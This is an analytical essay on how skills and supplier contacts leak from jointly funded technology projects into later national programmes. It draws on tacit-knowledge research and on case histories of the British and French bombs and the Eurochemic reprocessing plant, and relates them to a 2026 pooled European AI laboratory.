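# Know-how leakage from shared technology projects to later national programmes

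## What know-how leakage is and why it matters for pooled AI projects

Know-how leakage is the movement of skills, designs or supplier contacts from a technology project to an effort that the project's sponsors did not intend to support. It is a persistent problem for pooled projects, in which several states jointly fund, staff and govern the development of one technology. A pooled project can remove a member's reason to run a national programme, which would build the same technology under the member's sole control, because the member gets the product for part of the cost and has a say in how the project runs. But the member also sends engineers to the project, and after some years they may be the people best able to build the technology in a national programme. Organisers can try black-box supply, in which members receive working equipment or its output but not the design or the skills to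 make it. Members then learn less, but they stay dependent on whoever holds the design, and that dependence tempts states to start national programmes.

In 2026 the dilemma reached frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* counted 73 cutting-edge models released by the United States and China in 2024, and 13 by the rest of the world. Early in 2026 it proposed that middle powers pool the cost of development, since catching up was probably beyond any one of their budgets. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), complying meant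 switching both models off for all customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department dropped the controls on 30 June in return for security commitments, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The quick reversal did little to reassure the allies. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argued that Washington had acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and had not seriously considered its allies, which left them with no grievance to resolve through negotiation. In October Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, explained closer work with Canada on AI by the fear that "decisions taken elsewhere can put our businesses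 and essential services at risk", as quoted in The Standard's *From minerals to AI, EU and Canada to forge new alliance* (2026). On 2 December seven European states launched a joint non-profit AI laboratory.

Whether such a laboratory would also prepare its members to run their own programmes depends on how much of the work people can learn only by doing it.

### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and personal contact and that documents do not fully convey. It is harder to move or guard than a drawing, which a government can copy, steal or lock in a safe. The concept comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain and who said that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis, in *The Less Apparent Component*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, traces the idea to Polanyi's opposition to the state planning of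 science. On this account, such knowledge is too personal for any state to possess, so officials cannot manage research and should leave scientists to themselves. Despite this origin, the concept became a standard tool for studying government weapons programmes.

Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, published the best-known field study of the idea in 1974. He studied laboratories trying to copy the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. None of them got one running from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had dealt in person with someone who had already built one, and contact with a go-between who had only heard how to do it was not enough. Dennis describes the same pattern for the cyclotron, the early particle accelerator that Ernest Lawrence invented at Berkeley. Lawrence's group published many papers on the machine, yet builders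 elsewhere often failed until they had one of his students on hand. When Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, decided to build a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure it worked.

In these cases, a visitor from the original laboratory saved the copyists time by helping them get past failures that the pioneers had already been through. The cases do not show that a newcomer must have a teacher, since the first builders of both machines had none. The same saving of time is the thing to look for in the larger cases.

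The most influential application of the idea of tacit knowledge to state programmes is Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's 1995 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, quotes their definitions. Explicit knowledge is "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", so files and papers can carry it. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", so impersonal means cannot transfer it effectively. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons needs both, and that experienced designers pass on the tacit part to new ones. This is why their title refers to "uninvention". If a generation of designers retired without successors, a later government could not simply look up the skill and would have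 to work much of it out again.

Part of their evidence came from interviews with people who had worked in the American weapons laboratories. Designers there spoke of the judgement needed to tell whether a seemingly minor design change would matter. Computer simulations did not replace this judgement. Dennis, who draws on this research and on the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson's, reports that 10 to 30 percent of American nuclear tests checked the simulations rather than a particular weapon, and that designers were often content when a result fell within 25 percent of the prediction. The national laboratories needed roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and at the height of the Cold War the United States had only 50 such designers.

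The other part was the record of later bomb programmes. Soviet spies obtained plans of the American implosion bomb, in which explosives compress a sphere of plutonium, but the Soviet Union still took four years to make one, slightly longer than the wartime Manhattan Project had taken to produce the original. Dennis adds the case of Livermore, which the US government set up in 1952 as its second weapons laboratory. Livermore's staff could read everything that Los Alamos, the first laboratory, had written down, but their first two tests failed, one so completely that the tower holding the device was left standing.

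Each piece of this evidence has weaknesses. Designers who say that nobody can easily replace their judgement have a professional interest in saying so, and in 1995, with a ban on nuclear testing under negotiation, they had a particular reason to stress it. The Soviet Union's four years covered both relearning skills and building an entire nuclear industry. Dennis himself notes that Livermore's staff had set out to make weapons completely different from those of Los Alamos, with novel materials, so inexperience is only one explanation of the fizzles. A first, crude weapon may also need far less refinement than veteran designers had in mind. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing the design, although a shortage of uranium-235 forced that choice.

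Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably will not stop a determined programme, but will make it fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. If so, the best measure of a leak's harm or benefit is the number of years it saves the later programme. A leak saves less time as the technology ages. PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it.

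### The channels

Returning staff are the most important carriers of know-how, at least in the nuclear record. Carrigan studied where states that built nuclear weapons, or came close, found their scientists and engineers. In nearly every successful case, from Britain, France and China in the 1950s to Pakistan and India, they sent their own people to foreign laboratories in the early years, often under the heading of civilian energy, and then called them home to build up the national programme. They almost never recruited from abroad. The mass departure of unemployed Soviet weapons scientists to hostile states, which Western governments feared after 1991, did not happen. Dennis mentions an apparent exception, Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist who seems to have taught Iranian engineers how to make the electronics for fast-acting detonators. One hired expert does not overturn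 Carrigan's finding, which matters for pooled projects in particular because their staff are normally secondees who later return home.

Documents travel more easily but seem to help less on their own. According to Carrigan, specifications in a 1960 report by the centrifuge engineer Gernot Zippe helped Iraq's centrifuge team. But in 1982 China reportedly gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons, and Dennis judges that this hardly changed how fast Pakistan built its own bomb, since Pakistani engineers still had to learn the skills needed to use the blueprints.

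Supplier contacts are a simpler kind of knowledge. A programme needs firms that can make unusual parts to close tolerances, and someone who has ordered such parts before knows which firms to ask and what to specify. The best-known case is A. Q. Khan, who took centrifuge know-how from the European enrichment company Urenco to Pakistan. These contacts can save a programme a long search, but it still needs to know how to run the equipment it buys.

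Training in manufacture covers what technicians know and designers may never have thought to write down. Iran's enrichment programme had the materials and plenty of information for building centrifuges, but a significant number of the machines still destroyed themselves. According to Carrigan, the engineers eventually discovered that the technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and a trace of sweat was enough to unbalance a rotor turning at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute. Fabric gloves solved the problem. An hour on the floor of a working plant would have taught the Iranians the same thing, and by Carrigan's estimate they lost a number of centrifuges and probably weeks of work. The example shows that a decisive piece of know-how can be trivial, and that competent people can work it out unaided.

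Founders who leave are the channel most typical of AI, where private companies hold most of the skill. A researcher quits, starts a firm and hires former colleagues. A government may then adopt the firm as its national champion, funding or favouring it as the country's own supplier. The Standard reported that Canada did much the same in October 2026, when it invested C$1.6 billion in the AI company Cohere. Ordinary hiring works similarly. Leicht calls the recruitment of former employees of the leading AI laboratories "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage". He would rely on it to get a pooled project started, but expects it to become less useful as the laboratories separate their teams. The leaders he hopes to recruit are largely citizens of the middle powers now working elsewhere, which would make them returning nationals in Carrigan's terms.

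Some departures are planned. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reports that the founders of the European laboratory launched in December 2026 envisage new companies growing out of its results, though they have not settled the licences for reusing its models. A company that the sponsors hoped for is a return on their money, and it counts as leakage only if it serves a purpose they did not intend.

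### Three kinds of leakage

The same know-how can pose different problems depending on which state receives it. Member leakage goes to the national programme of a state that belongs to the pooled project, and outsider leakage goes to a state that does not. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was a source of both. Britain, a partner in the Manhattan Project, could consult him in person after the war, while the Soviet Union had the documents he had passed to its spies. According to Dennis, both countries had trouble reproducing the American bomb and had to reinvent much of the skill.

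When someone leaves a private firm, no joint project between states is involved. The know-how belongs to a company, the person leaving has an employment contract, and the usual remedies are trade-secret law and better pay. Member leakage, on the other hand, may break no rule. A government that has paid its share can reasonably say that the training of its staff was part of what it paid for, and partners who dislike this have to address it in the founding agreement. They need security vetting, secrecy law and export controls to prevent outsider leakage. Anyone who treats the three as the same problem will tend to recommend the wrong remedy and misuse evidence. For example, we can learn something about how AI skill travels from a start-up whose founders left an American company, but very little about how a treaty partner behaves.

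In practice the categories can overlap, so that a private company's staffing becomes a matter of national security. For some weeks, the June directive barred Anthropic's own foreign employees, even those working in the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. National Law Review pointed to the concept of a "deemed export", under which letting a foreign colleague use a controlled technology can count as sending it abroad.

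### A test for each case

Claims that one project "fed" another are easy to make and hard to check. Five questions make the cases comparable.

- Who moved? The answer should be a person or a team with a known post, since a general statement that experts went home cannot be checked.
- What did they carry? Design experience, a set of drawings, a list of suppliers and a year on the factory floor have different value, and many people on a large project see only one corner of it.
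- What did the receiving state or firm build, and does it resemble what the carriers had worked on?
- How long did it take, compared with programmes that had no such help?
- Would they have built it anyway? A state with money, trained scientists and a strong motive might have arrived at the same place a few years later.

South Africa's nuclear programme shows how hard it is to measure know-how leakage, even with good evidence. South Africans learned at other countries' national laboratories rather than in a pooled project, but the same questions apply. Carrigan names people who gained experience abroad. Waldo Stumpf, later head of the country's Atomic Energy Board, worked on the German fast breeder reactor programme at Karlsruhe. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and one of them, J. W. de Villiers, also came to lead the board.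 The knowledge they brought back was mostly civilian, although some South Africans had worked beside veterans of the Manhattan Project. South Africa later built an enrichment industry and nuclear weapons, which it dismantled in the early 1990s. More than a decade passed between the first postings abroad and the first weapon, so South Africans could also have learned a great deal at home.

The case offers little evidence on the last question. South Africa already had scientists who understood nuclear theory well before it sent anyone overseas, and experience with a breeder reactor is quite different from experience designing a bomb. Carrigan thinks the government had to look abroad at first, which is plausible, but she chose her cases from states that succeeded or made significant progress. A fair comparison would also need to include the many countries that never built a weapon, even though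 their students trained in the same laboratories under the same American civilian nuclear programme.

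## The wartime atomic project and the British and French bombs

The American, British and Canadian effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War is the clearest case of member leakage. In 1943 Britain gave up its own project and sent its scientists to work on the American one. The United States stopped sharing nuclear information in 1946, and some of the same scientists then built a British bomb, which they tested in 1952. French scientists who had spent part of the war at a laboratory in Montreal went home and built France's first reactor, and France tested a bomb in 1960. Canada, which had hosted the laboratory, never built a bomb.

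### The Quebec Agreement

Britain was ahead at first. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists in Birmingham, predicted that a fairly small mass of pure uranium-235 would explode, and outlined a way to assemble it in a weapon. A group of senior scientists, the MAUD Committee, studied the idea for a year and recommended going ahead. By September 1941 Churchill and his chiefs of staff had agreed. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, this made Britain the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb. When Roosevelt proposed a joint project, the British were unenthusiastic because they thought they led in the science.

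A year later Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant to separate uranium isotopes. The US Army had meanwhile taken over the American effort, the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves. According to Fakley's *The British Mission* (1983), the Army's security rules cut the exchange of information with Britain to little more than one method of enriching uranium and the use of heavy water, which slows neutrons in a reactor. Fakley, an official at the British Ministry of Defence, based this short history on the work of Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British programme.

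Roosevelt and Churchill restored cooperation when they signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August. Its premise was that the bomb would come sooner if the two countries pooled "all available British and American brains and resources". They agreed not to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell third parties about the work without each other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian, would supervise the work. Canada had not signed, but Churchill had suggested giving it a seat, as his letter to the Canadian prime minister shows (Churchill Archives Centre, 1943).

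The rules on information were looser for science than for industry. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could learn about everything, and scientists could talk freely with those in the other country working on the same part of the problem. The two countries could share information on the design, construction and operation of large plants only if it would help finish the bomb sooner, and only under separate arrangements approved by the committee. Churchill also let the American president decide what share Britain would have in any post-war industrial or commercial benefits.

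The agreement therefore firmly prohibited outsider leakage but barely addressed member leakage. No clause prevented a partner from building its own bomb after the war or limited how scientists could use their training once they returned home. The restrictions on plant design and commercial use came closest, but they concerned factories more than people. The two governments wanted to finish a weapon during the war and left postwar arrangements to later negotiation.

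### What the British worked on

The British discovered how far behind they were when the two sides exchanged progress reports. They had spent about half a million pounds in 1943, but the Americans already expected their project to cost more than a billion dollars. James Chadwick, the senior British scientist, decided that Britain should abandon any idea of a wartime project at home and send its people to America. About 35 of them joined Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley, which was separating uranium isotopes electromagnetically, and most stayed until the end of the war.

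Fakley lists 19 British scientists at Los Alamos. The *Foreword* (2021) to a collection of papers on the laboratory's wartime science puts the number at two dozen, perhaps because it includes Chadwick and visiting consultants such as Niels Bohr. The British scientists joined existing groups, and six became group leaders. Frisch led the team that first demonstrated the critical mass of uranium-235, the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction. Egon Bretscher joined a group that was already thinking about fusion weapons.

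Most of the others worked on implosion and general bomb assembly. Peierls led a group of theorists, and James Tuck suggested explosive lenses, charges shaped so that the blast presses evenly on the plutonium from all sides. *Woolwich, Bruceton, Los Alamos* credits no single inventor for the lenses, which it says also drew on pre-war explosives research and other Anglo-American exchanges. William Penney, a mathematician who had studied shock waves for the Royal Navy, had the main task of predicting the bomb's blast damage, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

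The British had brought to Los Alamos some of the skill they later took home. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had wanted them largely for their knowledge of shock physics. His successor, Norris Bradbury, wrote in a letter quoted in *Who Invented the Trinity Nuclear Test's Christy Gadget?* (2021) that most of the experience in theoretical hydrodynamics had come from the British team. Hydrodynamics, the theory of how fluids move, was essential to implosion because the pressure makes metal flow like a liquid. Groves acknowledged a substantial British contribution but thought the United States could have managed without it.

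The Americans kept the British out of the groups that prepared plutonium and studied its chemistry and metallurgy. *The Bomb, the Hubris, and the Spectre* (2026) recounts that Groves also divided the staff into compartments, so the British team could not form a complete picture of the project. But the historian Spencer Weart said in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spencer Weart's Interview* (2018) that scientists shared information freely despite these barriers, including with the team in Canada, because they saw that they would get nothing done otherwise.

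### How the sharing ended

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after the defeat of Japan. According to Brown, Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about the agreement, and it had no effect. In November 1945 their successors, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, signed a memorandum with the Canadian prime minister that called for "full and effective cooperation".

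They soon disagreed about what that meant. Arneson describes the dispute in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal State Department memorandum. Britain had announced it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and it wanted American information to do so. Attlee argued that Britain was entitled to the information because it had voluntarily given up its own work during the war. Truman replied that he had meant basic science, and that nobody had told him he was promising plant designs or help in building and running plants. American officials also disliked the idea of plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack. Weart adds a commercial motive, since many people expected nuclear energy to take over the world economy within twenty years and the Americans hoped to dominate it.

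Congress then made most sharing illegal. Senator Brien McMahon's bill, which transferred the nuclear programme from the army to a civilian commission, originally offered the prospect of some scientific exchange with other countries. In February 1946, while Congress was debating it, news broke that a Soviet spy network had been operating in Canada. One of the spies was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the project's Montreal laboratory. Brown describes how the bill's section on "Dissemination of Information" became one on "Control of Information". By the time Truman signed the McMahon Act in August, passing on restricted data, civilian or military, could carry the death penalty. Leaks to the Soviet Union, partly through a British employee, had thus helped end American sharing with Britain. The administration had still not told Congress about the Quebec Agreement.

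It is less clear that the Act caused the British bomb. The Act removed a cheaper way of getting a bomb, but Britain already wanted one of its own. The government drew up contingency plans for making plutonium as early as September 1945, almost a year before Truman signed the Act. In January 1947 a small group of ministers, without those in charge of the economy, secretly approved a weapons programme. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told them that Britain could not accept an American monopoly and needed a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". In State Department files on later talks, a wartime member of the Combined Policy Committee recalled that the British had felt they could not give up weapons work, for domestic political reasons as well as for security.

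Britain also still had some bargaining power because of its uranium. From July 1946 it received half of all newly available ore, and its stocks grew while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 the three countries replaced the Quebec Agreement with an arrangement that gave the United States most of the ore and allowed exchanges of information in nine areas. Arneson conceded that his government shared less in these areas than Britain wanted because of the Act.

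The following year General Eisenhower offered Britain atomic bombs to persuade it to abandon its own programme, according to an unpublished official document that The Independent described. This would have been black-box supply, and Britain refused. There are conflicting accounts of the talks that December. In remarks that Arneson (1949) forwarded, the general manager of the US Atomic Energy Commission described a British suggestion that Britain should have substantially all the facilities on its own soil. Twelve days later the Wanganui Chronicle printed an agency report, *Partnership In Atomic Weapons* (1949), that Britain and Canada would give up making bombs in return for looser American secrecy. Neither idea went further. Any prospect of a joint programme disappeared in February 1950, when the British authorities exposed Klaus Fuchs, who had spied at Los Alamos and by then headed theoretical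 physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre.

### What Penney's team knew and what it had to work out

Penney, who led the design of the British bomb, had a good but uneven knowledge of the American one. *Test of Greatness*, a London Review of Books review of Brian Cathcart's 1994 history of the British bomb, reports that a rule at Los Alamos barred the non-American scientists from taking notes, but that Penney was close to Oppenheimer and even Groves counted him in the inner circle. He probably came home with a clear idea of the principles and components of a plutonium bomb and of how to test one. He did not know how to produce plutonium in quantity, or how to design and assemble a weapon from it.

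Some notes did reach Britain. Anthony French, one of the younger members of the mission, took notes on a neutron physics course that Enrico Fermi taught at Los Alamos. In 1947, back in England, he reworked them into a final version. *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy* (2008) describes the copy among Chadwick's papers. Fuchs had also taken notes in America. Cathcart asks how far Fuchs advanced the British programme as well as the Soviet one.

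The British copied the Nagasaki bomb to limit what they had to learn. John Corner, one of the team, later said that they dared not change anything in case the weapon failed. They filled the many remaining gaps by intuition, by improvisation and by questioning visiting American scientists. Penney found it harder to get people than money. A separate organisation under the engineer Christopher Hinton built the plutonium plant at Windscale, in north-west England.

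The gaps partly match the areas that the Americans had closed to the British. Press reports from Washington suggested that the British were seeking help with the metallurgy of the bomb, one of the subjects from which Groves had excluded them. But plutonium would have been difficult for any newcomer, and Penney also did not know how to assemble the weapon, although his colleagues had worked on this at Los Alamos. Their experience evidently did not give him command of the whole design, but it must have reduced the tacit knowledge, in MacKenzie and Spinardi's sense, that the team had to recover by trial and error.

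Britain tested its bomb on 3 October 1952 in the Monte Bello islands off Australia. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had opposed using the American test site in Nevada because the bomb might fail in front of the Americans. Britain took five years and nine months from the decision to build a weapon to the test, longer than the Soviet Union, which had no designers returning from Los Alamos. Money and industrial priority must therefore have greatly affected each country's pace, and the British timetable alone cannot show how much time the Los Alamos veterans saved.

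### From Montreal to the French bomb

When France fell in June 1940, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski of Frédéric Joliot's research team in Paris escaped to Britain with heavy water that the French government had bought in Norway. The British later moved their work to the Montreal Laboratory, which Canada's National Research Council had set up to design reactors. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History lists three more French scientists there: the chemists Bertrand Goldschmidt and Jules Guéron and the physicist Pierre Auger. Goldschmidt had also worked at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago.

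France had no seat on the Combined Policy Committee, and under the Quebec Agreement neither partner could share information with a third country without the other's consent. The knowledge these scientists took home was therefore leakage to an outsider, although they had worked inside the project with British approval. Groves had feared something like this. Weart says he distrusted any foreign scientist who seemed likely to seek patents or make independent deals with industry, and Halban and Kowarski fitted that description.

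After the war Joliot helped to found a French atomic energy commission, the CEA, and brought back the others except Halban, who stayed in Britain. When Weart interviewed them years later, they all said they would have refused to return if Halban had come too. The group set out to build a reactor in a country that was short of coal and had frequent power cuts.

Kowarski described how the French came to build the reactor Zoé in *Lew Kowarski* (1970), an American Institute of Physics oral history interview. The plan of March 1946 called for a reactor of a couple of hundred kilowatts that used uranium metal. By the summer of 1947 there was still no prospect of enough metal, so Goldschmidt proposed a much simpler reactor modelled on ZEEP, a heavy-water reactor that produced almost no power and whose construction Kowarski had supervised in Canada in 1945. A French version could use uranium oxide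 instead. The commission approved the change in late August, and Zoé started up less than sixteen months later, on 15 December 1948.

The speed astonished people, but Kowarski thought the task fairly easy for anyone who had done it before, because a reactor that produces no useful power needs no cooling system. It was basically a large tank of heavy water with uranium rods in it, and the designers could miss the best proportions by 10 percent without much loss. He also believed that people without his experience of ZEEP would not have known where to begin. Visitors from Berkeley gave the early builders of cyclotrons the same kind of help.

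Kowarski's Canadian experience covered only part of the job. He gave some of his notes on reactor calculations to a colleague from military intelligence, whose group had to study them. The colleague later told his subordinates that his role had been to get American secrets out of Kowarski. The notes did not cover the physics of oxide fuel, so Kowarski made rough estimates. The oxide also had to be dense, and nobody at the commission knew how to make it so. Jacques Stohr, a metallurgist with hardly any formal qualifications, worked out how to sinter it, heating the powder until its grains bonded into a solid, in furnaces he designed and built himself. Some of the uranium came from a pre-war deal with a Belgian mining company. Weart says a few freight cars of it had spent the war "conveniently lost" on a French railway siding.

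In 1949 Goldschmidt's chemists extracted the first French plutonium from fuel used in Zoé. By then the commission had taken two of the steps needed for a bomb, and the person in charge of each had done related work in the wartime project.

The bomb itself took another eleven years, partly for political reasons. Joliot, who had joined the Communist Party during the German occupation, said he would take no part in weapons work, and the government dismissed him in 1950. Weart dates the explicit decision to build a bomb to around Charles de Gaulle's return to power in 1958, although earlier governments had begun preparations. France tested its first weapon in 1960. None of the scientists from Montreal had worked at Los Alamos, so the French had nobody with Penney's experience and presumably had to work out most of the weapon design themselves.

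### Canada and the question of intent

Canada had as good a start as France. George Laurence, of the National Research Council in Ottawa, began experiments towards a chain reaction in 1940, working mostly at weekends. According to *The Establishment of the Montreal Laboratories and the Evolution to Chalk River*, he and a colleague from Queen's University built a sphere of uranium oxide and carbon, packed in paper bags, about 140 centimetres across. Canada then hosted the Montreal Laboratory. By 1945 the country had a working reactor, three years before France, as well as its own uranium mines and a seat on the committee that ran the project.

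University Affairs' *Rediscovering a secret science lab* reports that scientists at Chalk River, the laboratory's successor in Ontario, separated plutonium by a method developed in Montreal, but that Canada's work stopped at the production of fissile material. Matthieu Lavallée, who co-wrote a history of the laboratory, says in the article that many of its British and French researchers went home to play important roles in civilian and military programmes. The laboratory thus helped to train people for Canada, Britain and France, and the last two built bombs.

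The comparison is imperfect because many of the senior people in Montreal were British or French and left after the war. Some Canadians worked on the Manhattan Project in the United States, but Canada sent no mission to Los Alamos on the British scale. France didn't either, yet it built a bomb once its leaders wanted one. The experience people gained in Montreal made a weapons programme easier to start in all three countries, but their governments decided whether to have one. Canada's government did not choose to have one, whereas British ministers thought Britain's standing, particularly in Washington, depended on a bomb.

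### How much did participation contribute?

Fakley, following Gowing, says there is no dispute that the wartime work benefited Britain considerably, and that the post-war programme would have taken a very different course without it. Weart gives most of the credit to Montreal and traces both Britain's reactors and its nuclear deterrent to the work there. Neither estimates how many years Britain saved, and both had close ties to people involved. Penney edited Fakley's text, and Weart came to the subject by organising Kowarski's papers. Weart's claim also seems too strong. The Windscale reactors, which made the plutonium for the British bomb, used graphite, whereas the Canadian ones used heavy water, so the Windscale engineers cannot simply have repeated what others had built in Canada.

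Britain would very probably have built a bomb even without joining the American project. Before the Quebec Agreement it already had the Frisch–Peierls calculation, a method of separating isotopes that its scientists considered feasible, and a government that wanted the weapon. In 1942 it lacked steel and labour, but these would have become easier to find after the war. When Britain joined the Americans, it stopped most of its own work for the rest of the war. Otherwise it would have kept a small programme going and would not have had to start from nothing in 1947.

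Britain's work after the break is further evidence of its capability. By 1957 it was testing hydrogen bombs, which nobody had known how to build when the British mission left Los Alamos. According to Fakley, when the two countries resumed cooperation in 1958, they found that their weapons technology had developed in remarkably similar ways during the eleven years apart. Participation therefore probably mattered most for the first British bomb, for which it gave Penney a proven design to copy.

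France is harder to judge. In 1939 Joliot's team found that uranium could sustain a chain reaction, and it took out patents and arranged supplies of uranium and heavy water before the Germans arrived. Weart thinks France would surely have tried to do something after the war, but that it was uncertain whether it would attempt a full nuclear industry. Without Kowarski and Goldschmidt, the first reactor and the first plutonium would probably have come later. Even so, a delay of a year or two might not have postponed the 1960 test, since France spent much of the 1950s building reactors and had not yet decided to make a bomb.

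Neither country quite fits the pattern of training abroad that Carrigan found, because nobody had planned the wartime work as training. Britain sent accomplished scientists to help win the war, and the French scientists had left to escape the Germans. Their governments later made use of the experience they had gained.

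## Eurochemic and the national reprocessing plants

European governments agreed in December 1957 to found Eurochemic, a company that would reprocess used fuel from nuclear reactors. Unlike the wartime atomic project, it was meant partly to provide training. In reprocessing, chemists dissolve the fuel and separate the unburned uranium and newly formed plutonium from the radioactive waste. A country can then use both materials to make new fuel, or use the plutonium to make a bomb.

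Eurochemic built a plant at Mol in Belgium and ran it from 1966 to 1974. According to the Historical Archives of the European Union's *European Company for the Chemical Processing of Irradiated Fuels*, the company's stated aims included helping to train specialists and so promoting the peaceful production of nuclear energy in western Europe. An engineer who left Mol to work in a national industry at home was therefore doing what the founders wanted. But they also wanted the company to become the nucleus of a European reprocessing industry, and a national plant that took work away from it did not serve that aim. In this case, know-how leakage means using training from Mol to help a national plant compete with Eurochemic.

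### Why the members pooled the work

In the late 1950s only two plants in Europe reprocessed fuel, Windscale in Britain and Marcoule in France, and both were modest. *Eurochemic*, a history published by Belgoprocess, the Belgian company that later took over the site, describes how much people then expected of nuclear power. When Prince Albert laid the foundation stone in July 1960, a Belgian minister predicted that the price of nuclear electricity would fall by 20 percent. Optimists thought that reprocessing would complete the system and make the energy supply practically limitless.

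The plan came from the OEEC, which coordinated western Europe's economic recovery after the war. Its nuclear committee's report of September 1957, described in the Swedish government's (1958) bill on joining, proposed the company, a European nuclear agency and controls to keep the OEEC's nuclear work peaceful. The founders were thus happy for the members' civilian industries to acquire the skill, but did not want it to serve a weapons programme.

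A ratification bill before the Belgian Chamber of Representatives lists Eurochemic's twelve founding states: West Germany, Austria, Belgium, Denmark, France, Italy, Norway, the Netherlands, Portugal, Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey. Spain joined in 1959. Britain was not a member. Private partners, mainly electricity producers, also put in money. Belgium, France and Germany together held more than half of the shares. The partners first set aside $21.4 million to build the plant and later had to raise this to $35.75 million.

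France differed from the other countries because its atomic energy commission, the CEA, had run the plant at Marcoule since 1958. The treaty text in the Austrian Parliament's *Convention on the Constitution of the European Company for the Chemical Processing* lists the CEA itself among the founders, alongside governments such as the German and the Belgian. One of the joint plant's owners was therefore already reprocessing fuel, and probably had more know-how to contribute at Mol than to gain.

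### What people could learn at Mol

About a hundred young specialists from the member countries spent six years preparing the plant. By 1966 Eurochemic employed 378 people of thirteen nationalities. Belgoprocess does not break this number down by country, so the figure does not show how many Germans or Italians had the chance to learn.

Much of the training was practical. Staff trained in the research building on a trial version of the plant's main equipment, a pulsed column, in which a solvent draws uranium and plutonium out of the dissolved fuel. King Baudouin opened the plant on 7 July 1966, but regular operation began only in 1968, after the company had spent another two years training people and finishing the installation.

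The plant treated 181.5 tonnes of natural and low-enriched uranium, from which it separated 677 kilograms of plutonium. It also treated 30.6 tonnes of highly enriched fuel. The company's own total, in a report held by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch nuclear energy archive, is slightly higher, at about 220 tons. The fuel came from many reactors, whose elements differed in length and alloy. This variety must have made the Mol plant good for training but difficult to run.

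Firms also learned from building the plant. Companies from all thirteen countries supplied materials, and builders from several of them won contracts for different parts of the plant. Belgoprocess says that this work gave the partners expertise in building advanced nuclear plants. The contractors' engineers may have taken home as much useful knowledge as Eurochemic's own staff.

Published accounts of Eurochemic are enthusiastic but vague about where its specialists went next. When the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency announced its *History of the Eurochemic Company, 1956-1990* (1996), by the historian Jean-Marc Wolff, it said that Eurochemic had "trained large numbers of specialists" and had made it easier for western European countries to share the technology. Belgoprocess adds that early employees later filled key positions in international nuclear organisations and companies. Neither gives a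 name or a number. Both have reason to praise the project, since the agency sponsored it and Belgoprocess inherited it.

### WAK at Karlsruhe

West Germany is the obvious place to look for effects of the training because it was one of Eurochemic's main funders and then built its own reprocessing plant, WAK, at Karlsruhe.

The idea came from a private chemical company, Hoechst, which sent the federal ministry a study in 1960 for a plant that would treat 25 tonnes a year, according to *Die Wiederaufarbeitung von Kernbrennstoffen in der BRD* (Baumgärtner and Merz, 1970). Hoechst wanted to build it on its own land and to use Purex, a process that separates uranium and plutonium with an organic solvent. At the end of 1964 the ministry decided on a state-owned plant for 40 tonnes a year instead. Hoechst, Bayer, Nukem and Gelsenberg set up a joint company to operate it, and an engineering consortium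 called IGK drew up the plans. Construction began in 1967 and active operation in the autumn of 1971, according to *Operating experience with WAK*.

Some named people connect the two sites. *Beschreibung eines Kontrollexperimentes in der Wiederaufarbeitungsanlage EUROCHEMIC* (Kraemer, von Baeckmann and colleagues, July 1969) describes a control experiment inside the plant at Mol, probably a trial of ways to keep track of uranium and plutonium. Kraemer, von Baeckmann and their colleagues worked at the Karlsruhe research centre, whose joint development programme with WAK's operators included tracking fissile material. The centre therefore had people who knew the Mol plant at first hand, but they had gone there for a particular task, when WAK was already nearing completion. An engineer who spent several years on the staff at Mol and then took a post at WAK would be much stronger evidence, but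 neither Belgoprocess nor Baumgärtner and Merz name one.

Shared contractors are plausible, since German firms could win work at Mol and IGK would have been an obvious place for engineers with that experience to work. However, Baumgärtner and Merz do not list the firms in IGK, and Belgoprocess does not list those that built Mol.

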